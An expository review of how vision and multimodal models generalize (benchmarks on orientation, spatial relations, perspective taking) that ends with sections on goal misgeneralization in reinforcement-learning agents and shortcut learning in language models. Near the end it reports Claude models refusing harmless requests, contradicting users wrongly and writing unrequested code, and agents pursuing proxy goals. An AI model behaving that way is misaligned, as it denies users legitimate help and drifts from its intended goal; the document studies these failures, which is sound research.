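Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* For each point gained on ImageNet, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The accuracy gap between photographs from Europe and Africa averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. The gap did not narrow with more training images or more parameters, although the estimates were too uncertain to show a clear trend.

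They also report that the gap between regions is more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. This overstates the change, because a model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large gap. The more useful finding is that accuracy improved almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict accuracy on unusual images, found a similar pattern by income in a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Better models were more accurate for all income groups but gained more points on high-income homes.

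Some of the remaining errors on Dollar Street come from the labels. The photographers supplied these, and Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with 18.1% of them. A second group from six countries checked the disputed labels and rejected nearly half, so perhaps 9% of all labels are doubtful. People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the disputed labels about as often as outsiders did, so local differences in word meaning are an unlikely explanation.

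The effects of region and income are also hard to separate. None of the annotated European photographs comes from a low-income home, and *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) notes that all 45 pictures from Canada come from one household.

Despite the slow progress, an encoder's vectors can already contain the information needed to recognise many of these objects. Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street's training photographs, leaving the encoder unchanged. Accuracy on the test photographs rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the largest gap between regions shrank from 17.1 points to 5.5. Much of that gain may come from learning how Dollar Street names things. But the retrained model also did better on GeoDE, a collection of household photographs from six regions that was not used in the retraining. Accuracy there rose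 from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

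## Orientation, viewpoint and spatial relations in multimodal language models

Retraining one layer, without changing the encoder, let an ImageNet-trained network correctly name many Dollar Street objects it had got wrong. Errors by multimodal language models are harder to trace, because a language model processes the encoder's output to produce the answer.

LLaVA, an open model that many studies use, has the usual design. Its CLIP encoder turns a picture 224 pixels wide into 256 patch vectors. A small network called an adapter converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question and writes an answer. Training adjusts the adapter and the language model but often leaves the encoder unchanged.

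If *f*(*x*) stands for the encoder's vectors for picture *x*, *q* for the question and *g* for everything after the encoder, then

answer = *g*(*f*(*x*), *q*).

If the encoder gives two pictures identical vectors, so that *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), the model has to treat them alike, however good *g* is. Real encoders rarely do this, so a model's failure on two similar pictures could come from either *f* or *g*.

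### Pictures with nearly the same CLIP vector

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for pairs close to that extreme. They compared pictures by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. They kept a pair if the similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 for the DINOv2 encoder of the same size, which learned from images alone. They used the DINOv2 threshold to check that the pictures looked different.

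Tong and colleagues found a visible difference between the pictures in 150 of these pairs and wrote a question about each difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. Their test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 300 questions with two answer options each. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair, so random guessing would score about 25%.

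GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns: orientation and direction, presence of a feature, state (such as whether the ground is wet), number, relative position, colour, physical structure, text, and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues tested ten CLIP-style models on matching pictures to their descriptions, using 15 pairs of pictures per pattern. They concluded that more parameters and training data helped with only two of the nine patterns, colour and state. The table shows some of the models' results on three of the other seven, all with pictures 224 pixels wide.

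| Model | Parameters, image and text encoders (millions) | Orientation | Relative position | Viewpoint | Average of nine patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 428 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 | 13.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 23.7% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 25.2% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 877 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 986 | 20.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 39.3% |
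| EVA-02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5,045 | 13.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The orientation results fit Tong and colleagues' conclusion, since the best model got only 4 of the 15 pairs right, about what guessing would give. The viewpoint results fit it less well, because SigLIP and DFN each got 8 pairs right and OpenAI's model got 2. Model size explains little of the difference, since the EVA-02 model has five times as many parameters as DFN's but a lower average score. Some of the OpenAI model's deficit comes from the test itself, because Tong and colleagues chose pairs for which that model's vectors were nearly identical.

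### MMVP scores in 2023 and since

GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that took images, got 38.7% of the MMVP pairs right in late 2023. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so a model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets one right but scores nothing. Most of the other multimodal models scored below 25%. The original LLaVA got 5.5%, as one would expect if the language model could barely distinguish the two pictures in each pair.

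Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, but the models were scored by pairs of questions. Depending on how the volunteers' mistakes were spread, they got between about 91% and 96% of the pairs right, more than 50 percentage points ahead of GPT-4V.

Models have since closed most of this gap. Wizwand's *vision understanding* page, which collects benchmark results from many papers, lists GPT-5 at 86.33%. That equals 259 of the 300 questions but not a whole number of the 150 pairs, so it should be compared with the volunteers' per-question score of 95.7%, not GPT-4V's 38.7%, which counts pairs. With 41 wrong answers, GPT-5 would have got 109 to 129 pairs fully right, or 73% to 86%. The questions have been public since January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

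GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and later ones are probably better still. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which covers a much wider range of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5 by 11 to 24 points on each of three scores. Adding parameters helped less consistently on that benchmark. In the open Qwen3.5 family, the version with 397 billion parameters beat the one with 35 billion by 10 and 12 points on two of the scores, but scored 4 points lower on the third.

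### Left, right, on and under

MMVP has few questions about any one spatial relation, and its pictures differ in many ways. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, isolated spatial relations by photographing the same household objects in different arrangements. One set of four photographs, taken with the camera on a tripod, shows a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. Another set shows one object in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of a second object on a black tabletop. Their test, What'sUp, has 205 such sets. For each photograph, a model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

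Because every arrangement appears equally often, a model can't do well by assuming that mugs are usually on tables. Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31.0% and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 26.1%. The best of the 18 models, a version of BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scored 47.8%. People were correct on all 100 photographs they checked.

Training on more images didn't reliably improve scores on What'sUp. A version of BLIP trained on 129 million images scored 30.4%, compared with 38.5% for one trained on 14 million. Kamath and colleagues describe the 14 million and 129 million as parameters, but in BLIP's naming they count training images. XVLM improved from 31.5% to 41.9% when its training set grew from 4 million to 16 million images. Kamath and colleagues think XVLM's lead comes from its training with boxes that mark where each object is.

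They also tested whether CLIP's image vectors encode relations consistently. If so, taking the vector for "mug on table", subtracting "mug under table" and adding "bowl under table" should give a vector closest to "bowl on table". This worked 9% of the time, compared with 61% for a similar test with colours and 25% for random choice among the four arrangements. The score was probably this low because moving the mug hardly changed the image's vector, so the result stayed closest to "bowl under table".

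Web captions offer little help in learning spatial words. Only about 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, or around 4 million, use a spatial preposition in its spatial sense, and many of those don't teach the relation. "Left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture, and a model can guess "a house above water" without using the picture. CLIP's training objective adds to the problem. To match "a mug left of a plate" to its picture, the encoder only has to score that caption above the others in the same batch, which will hardly ever include "a mug right of a plate".

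Kamath and colleagues tried to supply the missing contrast by fine-tuning on captions with swapped prepositions and by giving more weight to captions that contain prepositions. Neither change improved scores greatly, so the rarity of these words is probably not the whole explanation.

Their scores come from 2023 and are weak evidence about current systems. MMVP includes questions about relative position, and GPT-5 gets most of MMVP right, so models probably now have much less trouble with simple spatial relations from the camera's viewpoint. This evidence is indirect, and a model could still fail when the arrangement is unusual.

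### Pictures turned on their side

Orientation is one of the simplest spatial facts about a picture. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) rotates photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counterclockwise and asks models to choose the angle. It excludes photographs whose orientation people couldn't tell, such as a tabletop seen from above. The table gives accuracy on a set of 50 photographs, each shown in all four orientations, when models weren't asked to reason step by step.

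| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 90° and 270° added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 196 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 100 |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% | 72 |

The last column helps show what goes wrong. Suppose a model always notices that a picture is on its side but can't tell which way it has turned. If it answers "90" for a share *p* of all sideways pictures, it will be right on a share *p* of the 90-degree ones and 1 − *p* of the 270-degree ones. The two accuracies then add up to 100%, whatever the value of *p*. GPT-5's add up to exactly 100%, and those of the next three models come close.

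A simpler test supports this reading. Niu and colleagues showed GPT-4o only sideways pictures and asked whether each had been rotated clockwise or counterclockwise. It answered "counterclockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures rotated counterclockwise and for 259 of the 300 rotated clockwise. GPT-5 did better on a smaller version of this test, but the improvement didn't carry over to the four-way question.

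Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly shifted errors between pictures rotated 90 degrees and those rotated 270. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% at 90 degrees but fell from 19% to 3% at 270. Captions, depth maps and outlines of the objects didn't reliably help either. When Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but its scores at 90 and 270 degrees kept moving in opposite directions.

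One method did work for GPT-4o, and it used only what the model could already do:

1. Make four versions of the picture by turning it a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. Ask the model for the angle of each version.
3. Subtract the extra turn from each answer.
4. Take the answer that occurs most often.

One of the four versions is upright and one is upside down whatever the original angle, and GPT-4o recognises both well. With this method, its accuracy was between 80% and 88% at every angle, compared with 21% at 270 degrees without it. The method needs four calls per picture and assumes that the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

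GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on Qiu and colleagues' pairs of rotated photographs. That result doesn't show that the confusion between 90 and 270 degrees has gone, because a model can spot a rotated copy without knowing which way is up or naming the direction of rotation. The newest models in RotBench are from 2025. Recognising a turned object is a separate ability, and Gemini 1.5 came close to human accuracy on it in 2024.

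### What someone else in the picture sees

To answer a question about another person's view, a model must also work out how the scene looks from somewhere other than the camera. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) traces some of the first tests of this ability in these models to the psychologist Jean Piaget's "three mountains" task, which asks a child what a model landscape looks like from another seat. Psychologists distinguish knowing what another person can see (level 1) from knowing how it looks to them (level 2).

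*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipSet, a level 2 test in which the model must say how a string of characters looks to someone on the opposite side. A card that reads "16" from the camera's side would read "91" from across the table. Using flat strings avoids the complications of a 3D scene.

Most of the 103 models tested scored below chance, so they were making a consistent mistake rather than guessing. In about three quarters of the errors, the model answered from the camera's viewpoint. In control tests, the models were highly accurate at questions about what another person knows or believes, and better than chance at rotating strings when no other person was involved. They failed when they had to combine the two skills.

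*Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o also typically fail on spatial questions when a figure in the picture faces a different way from the camera. On another test, which used scenes built from toy bricks, LLaVA-1.5 answered 27% of such questions correctly, all of them about scenes shown from directly above.

The missing step is a short calculation. If the other person stands at position *t*, and *R* is the rotation that turns the camera's directions into theirs, an object at position *p* lies for them at

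*p*′ = *R*(*p* − *t*).

Suppose a person stands 4 metres in front of the camera, facing it, and a cup is 1 metre to the camera's left and 2 metres ahead. In (right, forward) coordinates, the cup's position relative to the person is *p* − *t* = (−1, 2) − (0, 4) = (−1, −2). Because the person faces the camera, a half turn is needed to convert this to their viewpoint. It reverses both signs and gives (1, 2), so the cup is 1 metre to the person's right.

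*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) uses separate programs to estimate the objects' 3D positions from one or more pictures. Ordinary software then converts these positions to the other viewer's frame, and the language model receives the result along with the question. This raised scores on questions about another viewer's perspective by about 10% without any retraining. The gain suggests that the change of viewpoint causes only some of the errors. Others may come from locating the objects or working out whose view the question means.

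FlipSet dates from February 2026, so it can't include the models released since. Of the weaknesses covered here, taking another viewpoint has the most recent evidence of widespread failure.

### Captions or images as the source of the problem

Tong and colleagues suspected that training with captions caused CLIP's failures, because an encoder trained only on images could separate the pictures that CLIP could not. But the two encoders had also learned from different images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training both kinds of encoder on the same 2 billion web images, with captions only for CLIP.

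They trained encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters and froze them. They then connected each encoder to the same 8-billion-parameter language model, using the same training questions, so any difference in the final scores should come from the encoder. The two image-only training methods were MAE and DINOv2's method, whose models include the Web-DINO encoder that trailed DINOv3 on ObjectNet. The table shows the share of MMVP pairs that the combined models got right.

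| Encoder parameters | DINOv2's method, web images | MAE, web images | CLIP, same images with captions | DINOv2's method, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37.3% | 36.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
| 2 billion | 38.0% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 32.7% |
| 3 billion | 42.7% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 31.3% |
| 5 billion | 44.7% | 38.0% | 39.3% | 34.0% |
| 7 billion | 48.0% | – | 39.3% | – |

With 1 billion parameters, the training method made almost no difference, while training on web images instead of ImageNet added about 5 points. With more parameters, encoders trained on web images with DINOv2's method kept improving, but CLIP's encoders and those trained on ImageNet barely improved. Adding parameters improved results substantially only with both a suitable training method and a large, varied set of images.

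Captions don't seem to be the cause, because MAE was also trained without them and improved no more than CLIP did. The advantage is specific to DINOv2's method, and MMVP probably favours it, since Tong and colleagues kept only pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart. The scores are also noisy, with a standard error of about 4 points each because the test has 150 pairs. The original DINOv2 encoder scored 47.3% with images 224 pixels wide but only 37.3% at 518 pixels.

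That first figure is close to the 48.0% of the 7-billion-parameter encoder, although DINOv2 has about 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 142 million selected images. Careful selection of images may have helped as much as having several times the parameters. Adding more images of the same kind did little for the largest encoder, whose MMVP score was 48.0% after 2 billion images and 46.0% after 8 billion.

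The choice of training images mattered most for questions about charts and documents. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter encoder on only the web images that showed charts, tables or documents, which were 1.3% of the total, repeating them to keep the amount of training constant. Its score on such questions rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, above the 36.1% of a CLIP encoder of the same size trained on all the images. A suitable set of images thus made up for the lack of captions, which had seemed essential for reading text in pictures.

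Training objectives still matter in other cases. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) found that encoders pretrained to classify images favour an image's overall category over the locations of things in it. Encoders pretrained on tasks that require an output for every part of an image could work better in a multimodal model, even when they were no better at classification.

### Whether the language model uses what the encoder supplies

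The rival explanation is that the encoder's vectors contain the answer but the language model fails to use them. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested this for rotation in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*. They asked four open models, three of them from the LLaVA family, how far a picture or an object in it had been rotated, and all four failed. They then fitted linear models to predict the angle from the encoders' vectors. The average error was below 3 degrees, and they concluded that the encoder was not at fault.

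The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. They fitted a new predictor for every set of pictures, and each set showed the same scene at many angles, one degree apart. The predictor learned from 80% of the angles and was tested on the rest, so it had nearly always trained on the same scene at almost the same angle as the test picture. For one of the models, it also had more than 3 million numbers per picture as input. Even raw pixels would probably pass this test. The result shows that the vectors change smoothly as a picture turns, but a language model needs a rule that works for pictures it hasn't seen. In Ding's experiments with household objects, the direction of view was encoded differently for each pair of objects, which suggests that such a rule may not exist in a simple form.

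Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared multimodal models with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between two pictures. In the matching task, a model sees a marked point in one picture and chooses the corresponding point from four in another. Reading the encoder's vectors directly gave good results, while the full models often fell to near chance. Their answers also resembled those of models that hadn't seen the picture.

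Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. The vectors remained nearly as useful in every layer of the language model as at the encoder's output. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model improved results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the adapter. This comparison somewhat favours the language model, which usually has far more parameters than the adapter, but together the tests are good evidence that these models had the information and didn't use it. Lee and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 was much worse at naming objects than its own CLIP encoder supports the same conclusion.

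Some visual information seems to get lost or damaged on the way through the model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model improves on the vectors it receives from the adapter in all six tasks tested. But on three tasks that involve outlining objects, even its best layer did worse than the SigLIP encoder before any multimodal training. Some of the visual information inside the language model also made the final answers worse.

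Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied which layers use visual information to produce the answer, using three models and twelve benchmarks. A predictor could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the last layers. Swapping internal vectors between runs changed the answer only when the swap was in the late layers.

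They also blurred the pictures step by step. Many answers stayed the same throughout and were still scored as correct, so the models can't have been relying on the fine detail that the blur removed. A high benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model gets from the picture, as it can when models answer questions with most of the patches removed.

Both the image encoder and the parts of the model after it seem to limit scores on MMVP, and their effects are of similar size. With the language model unchanged, Fan and colleagues' choice of encoder moved the score from 31.3% to 48.0%. In Tong and colleagues' tests, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% with pictures 336 pixels wide, while LLaVA-1.5, which has the same CLIP encoder but a newer language model and more varied training questions, scored 24.7%. Adding DINOv2's vectors to LLaVA-1.5's input raised the score only to 31.3%, so better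 training of the parts after the encoder had helped this model more than a second encoder did.

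## What the trends in vision suggest about goal misgeneralization in larger models

Some multimodal language models had the information they needed and still gave the wrong answer. Agents, which are systems that learn to act, can fail in a related way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for the outcomes the designers want. In new conditions, these agents stayed competent but pursued a goal that had matched the intended one only during training, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralization.

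### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor the first goal over the second.

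The agent's score hides much of this failure because the coin often lies on its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small lead could come entirely from greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Doing this in more levels helped further.

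They found a similar problem with two purely visual cues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent kept following despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could see the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization, because in the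 second the agent lost its skills.

### The argument from vision

Large image models make far fewer errors on unusual photographs than the classifiers of the 2010s did. Someone might expect goals to improve in the same way, reasoning as follows:

1. Image classifiers and agents fail for the same reason, which is that two cues agree in the training data and the model learns the wrong one.
2. Larger models learn from more varied data, which contain more cases where the two cues disagree.
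3. Training on such cases teaches a model to follow the right cue.
4. Larger models should therefore misgeneralize their goals less.

Shah and colleagues support part of this. They suggest more varied training data as a natural remedy for goal misgeneralization and note that more parameters, data or compute often make models more robust.

### Errors of ability and errors of aim

The first premise holds for only some vision errors. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model misgeneralizes a goal only if it is capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that it could do the task well after a little tuning. A network that has never learned what a chair looks like from above doesn't meet that condition. Much of the progress on unusual viewpoints probably came from larger networks learning what objects look like from more angles, and learning this about coins would not make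 the CoinRun agent more likely to pursue them.

Other vision errors are more like goal misgeneralization, such as the Dollar Street errors that retraining one layer fixed. Shortcuts can also cause a model to misidentify an object it could have recognised.

It is less clear that scale has reduced models' reliance on shortcuts. On CounterAnimal, even the largest CLIP encoders made nearly twice as many errors on hard backgrounds as on easy ones. Pretraining also did little to protect fine-tuned models from misleading cues in their fine-tuning data. Higher overall accuracy on unusual images is therefore weak evidence that a larger model has learned the intended goal.

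### Whether scale brings more variety

Whether the second premise holds depends on what is scaled up. Adding parameters does not add training cases, and Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the mix of its training images rather than their number. In practice, though, larger models are usually trained on more varied data too.

Research in robotics shows that pooling datasets doesn't always prevent shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examined robot controllers that learn by imitation from large collections of smaller datasets. Each dataset has little variety, and the datasets differ greatly from one another, which leads the controllers to learn shortcuts. In a hypothetical example, one laboratory records only cup-lifting, with the camera always on the left, and another records only drawer-opening, with the camera always on the right. The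 pooled data has two tasks and two camera positions, but a controller could still identify the task from the camera position alone.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how specific the missing variety in training can be. Their agent earned rewards for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned nothing. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields usually made sense. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

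A larger web dataset can remove one shortcut but introduce another. For example, CLIP-style models can be misled by written words in an image.

### How many counterexamples are enough

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not always enough in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that separate the two goals in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the separating levels are those with the cheese elsewhere. With ordinary training, the agent misgeneralized until these made up about 10% of the levels. A second game also needed about 10%, and the third about 1%.

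They also proved why rare counterexamples can fail. Suppose the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the intended goal from the proxy, the goal that merely resembles it. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level. Its average reward is therefore at most α below the best possible. If training can end with any agent within ε of the best, then

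α ≤ ε

means that it can end with an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere.

For example, suppose 1% of the training levels separate the intended goal from the proxy, and training typically ends 2 points short of a perfect score of 100. An agent could fail on every separating level and still get a typical score. It would then fall more than 80 points short in an environment where every level separates the goals and pursuing the proxy loses more than 80 points on each. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

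In the formula, doubling the number of levels without changing their mix leaves α the same, but a larger network or longer training may reduce ε, so that rarer counterexamples start to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this kind of effect in one game, where much longer training made the agent slightly more robust, but they did not compare networks of different sizes. Shah and colleagues called in 2022 for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale, but there still seems to be no published experiment that varies only an agent's number of parameters.

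### Why a network may prefer the worse cue

Even frequent counterexamples to a shortcut don't guarantee that a network learns the more predictive cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, a core cue predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 5% of the examples. They then made the shortcut 64 times as strong in the input.

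To measure the preference, they compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the best classifier's reliance on it.

Some reliance on an imperfect cue can be sensible, but networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut too much, and adding layers increased the bias. Linear networks were relatively unbiased.

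ResNet-18, a small standard image network, also relied too much on the larger shape in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, even when the smaller shape's colour was a more reliable guide to the label. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

These results count against the third premise, but they don't show that large models in general are worse. The networks in the first experiment had only 3,200 training examples, and depth is just one way of adding parameters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the correct label. If that holds, varied data that weaken the correlation could make the shortcut both less useful and less available.

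### Shortcuts in prompts

Language models offer more direct evidence, because researchers can run the same test on several sizes of one family. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They added a meaningless trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label. They also put the trigger in test inputs whose correct label was the opposite one, so a model that followed the trigger would get them wrong.

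The table averages their results over four tasks, three on the sentiment of reviews and one on offensive posts, for Meta's OPT models.

| Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy lost, trigger word | Accuracy lost, trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
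| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The trigger word reduced the largest model's accuracy by about twice as much as the other models', but the trigger sentence reduced accuracy by about the same amount at every size. In a comparison of two GPT-2 models, the smaller one scored about 50% on tasks with two answers, roughly what guessing would give, so it had not learned the task and its accuracy could not fall much further.

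Their other kind of task shows the opposite trend within the OPT family. The model had to find a film director's name in a sentence, and the trigger marked an actor's name instead. The trigger word lowered performance by 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 6.6 points for the largest.

It is also debatable whether following the trigger is a mistake. Four examples that all fit two rules don't show which rule the user wants, and a model that learns quickly from prompts will pick up both. Shah and colleagues saw this in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt told Gopher to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables, and included ten examples with expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the sum, but it had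 learned to ask a question first.

### Larger models resist some cues and follow others

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found opposite trends within the same models. They asked models to complete factual sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", first alone and then after some added text. For each word they measured

Δ = score with the added text − score without it,

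where the score is the number from which the model computes the word's probability. A positive Δ for a wrong word means that seeing it made the model favour it. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted Δ = *aN*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* and *b* are constants.

When the added text was a false statement, such as one naming Munich as the capital, Δ fell from 9.69 for the smallest model to 2.30 for the largest (*b* = −0.33). When the added text was an unrelated word, such as "Calculator", Δ rose from 0.82 to 1.97 (*b* = +0.22). The Pythia models, a separate family, showed the same two trends.

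Kukreja and colleagues explain this by proposing that larger models copy patterns from their input more readily but are also better at rejecting text that conflicts with what they know. An arbitrary word doesn't conflict with anything the model knows, so only copying affects how the model treats it. Even so, in the largest model the unrelated word had slightly less influence than the false statement. The results therefore show the two effects converging, not that larger models are worse overall. A higher score for a wrong word also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

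This result is useful for understanding goal misgeneralization because it depends on what the model knows. A larger model may not rely on a misleading cue if it has learned something that contradicts the cue, but the CoinRun agent had learned nothing that contradicted "go right".

Other evidence on model size is also mixed. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models can tell impossible events from merely improbable ones. The models' judgments depended partly on whether the words in a sentence were related. Smaller models did better in several families. For example, BLOOM models with up to 1.7 billion parameters beat those with 3 billion and 7 billion.

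### Cues that come from later training

The evidence so far concerns older or smaller models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in much newer ones and traced some of them to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Haiku could do the sum, but the wording of the question triggered the error. It wrongly said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

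Developers rarely publish their post-training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes of misgeneralization in Tülu 3, an open model whose data is public. Tülu 3 would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its post-training data included about 250 questions that assumed the wrong inventor, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, paired with answers correcting the mistake. The model had learned to reject questions of this form even when the inventor was right. They were a tiny part of about 940,000 examples, and the model's earlier pretraining had not prevented the error. Removing some of these questions, or adding similar ones about correctly credited inventions, reduced the error.

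The Tülu 3 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were all trained on the same examples at this stage. Murray and colleagues measured three unintended behaviors in each model, including very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. The smallest model showed them most consistently, but all three models had clearly learned them, and there was no obvious trend with size. This is probably the cleanest test of how size affects large models, though it covers only three behaviors.

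The results for Claude 4.5 are harder to interpret because they come from an automated search for prompts that cause each kind of failure. The table gives the share of the search's 75 final prompts that caused the failure.

| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress | 12% | 91% | 39% |
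| Writing code nobody asked for | 28% | 15% | 32% |

Opus, the top model in the range, did much better on the first two but not on the others. Anthropic hasn't published the models' sizes, and their training may differ in other ways. The percentages measure how easily the search found failures, not how often users encounter them.

### Grounds for optimism

The hopeful reading can hold even if larger models keep some shortcuts, as long as they make better use of the counterexamples they get. There is some evidence that they do. On rendered objects in unusual poses, a matching background helped weaker networks but not the strongest ones. If larger models also get closer to the best possible training score, the theorem more tightly limits how much they can rely on a proxy.

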